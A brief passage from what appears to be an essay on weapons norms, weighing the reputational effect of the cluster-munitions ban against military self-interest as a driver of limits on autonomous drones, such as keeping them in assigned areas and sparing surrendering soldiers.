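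A norm can also damage the reputations of states that reject it. Wan and colleagues argue that the ban on cluster munitions has done this to countries that use them, including those that never joined. They do not measure the damage, and it did not stop Russia or Ukraine from using the weapons.

Self-interest is more dependable, as it was with the limits on torpedoes. Even without inspections, commanders want drones that stay in their assigned area, stop when told and do not attack friendly troops. They have much less reason to make sure that a drone spares an enemy soldier who is trying to surrender.
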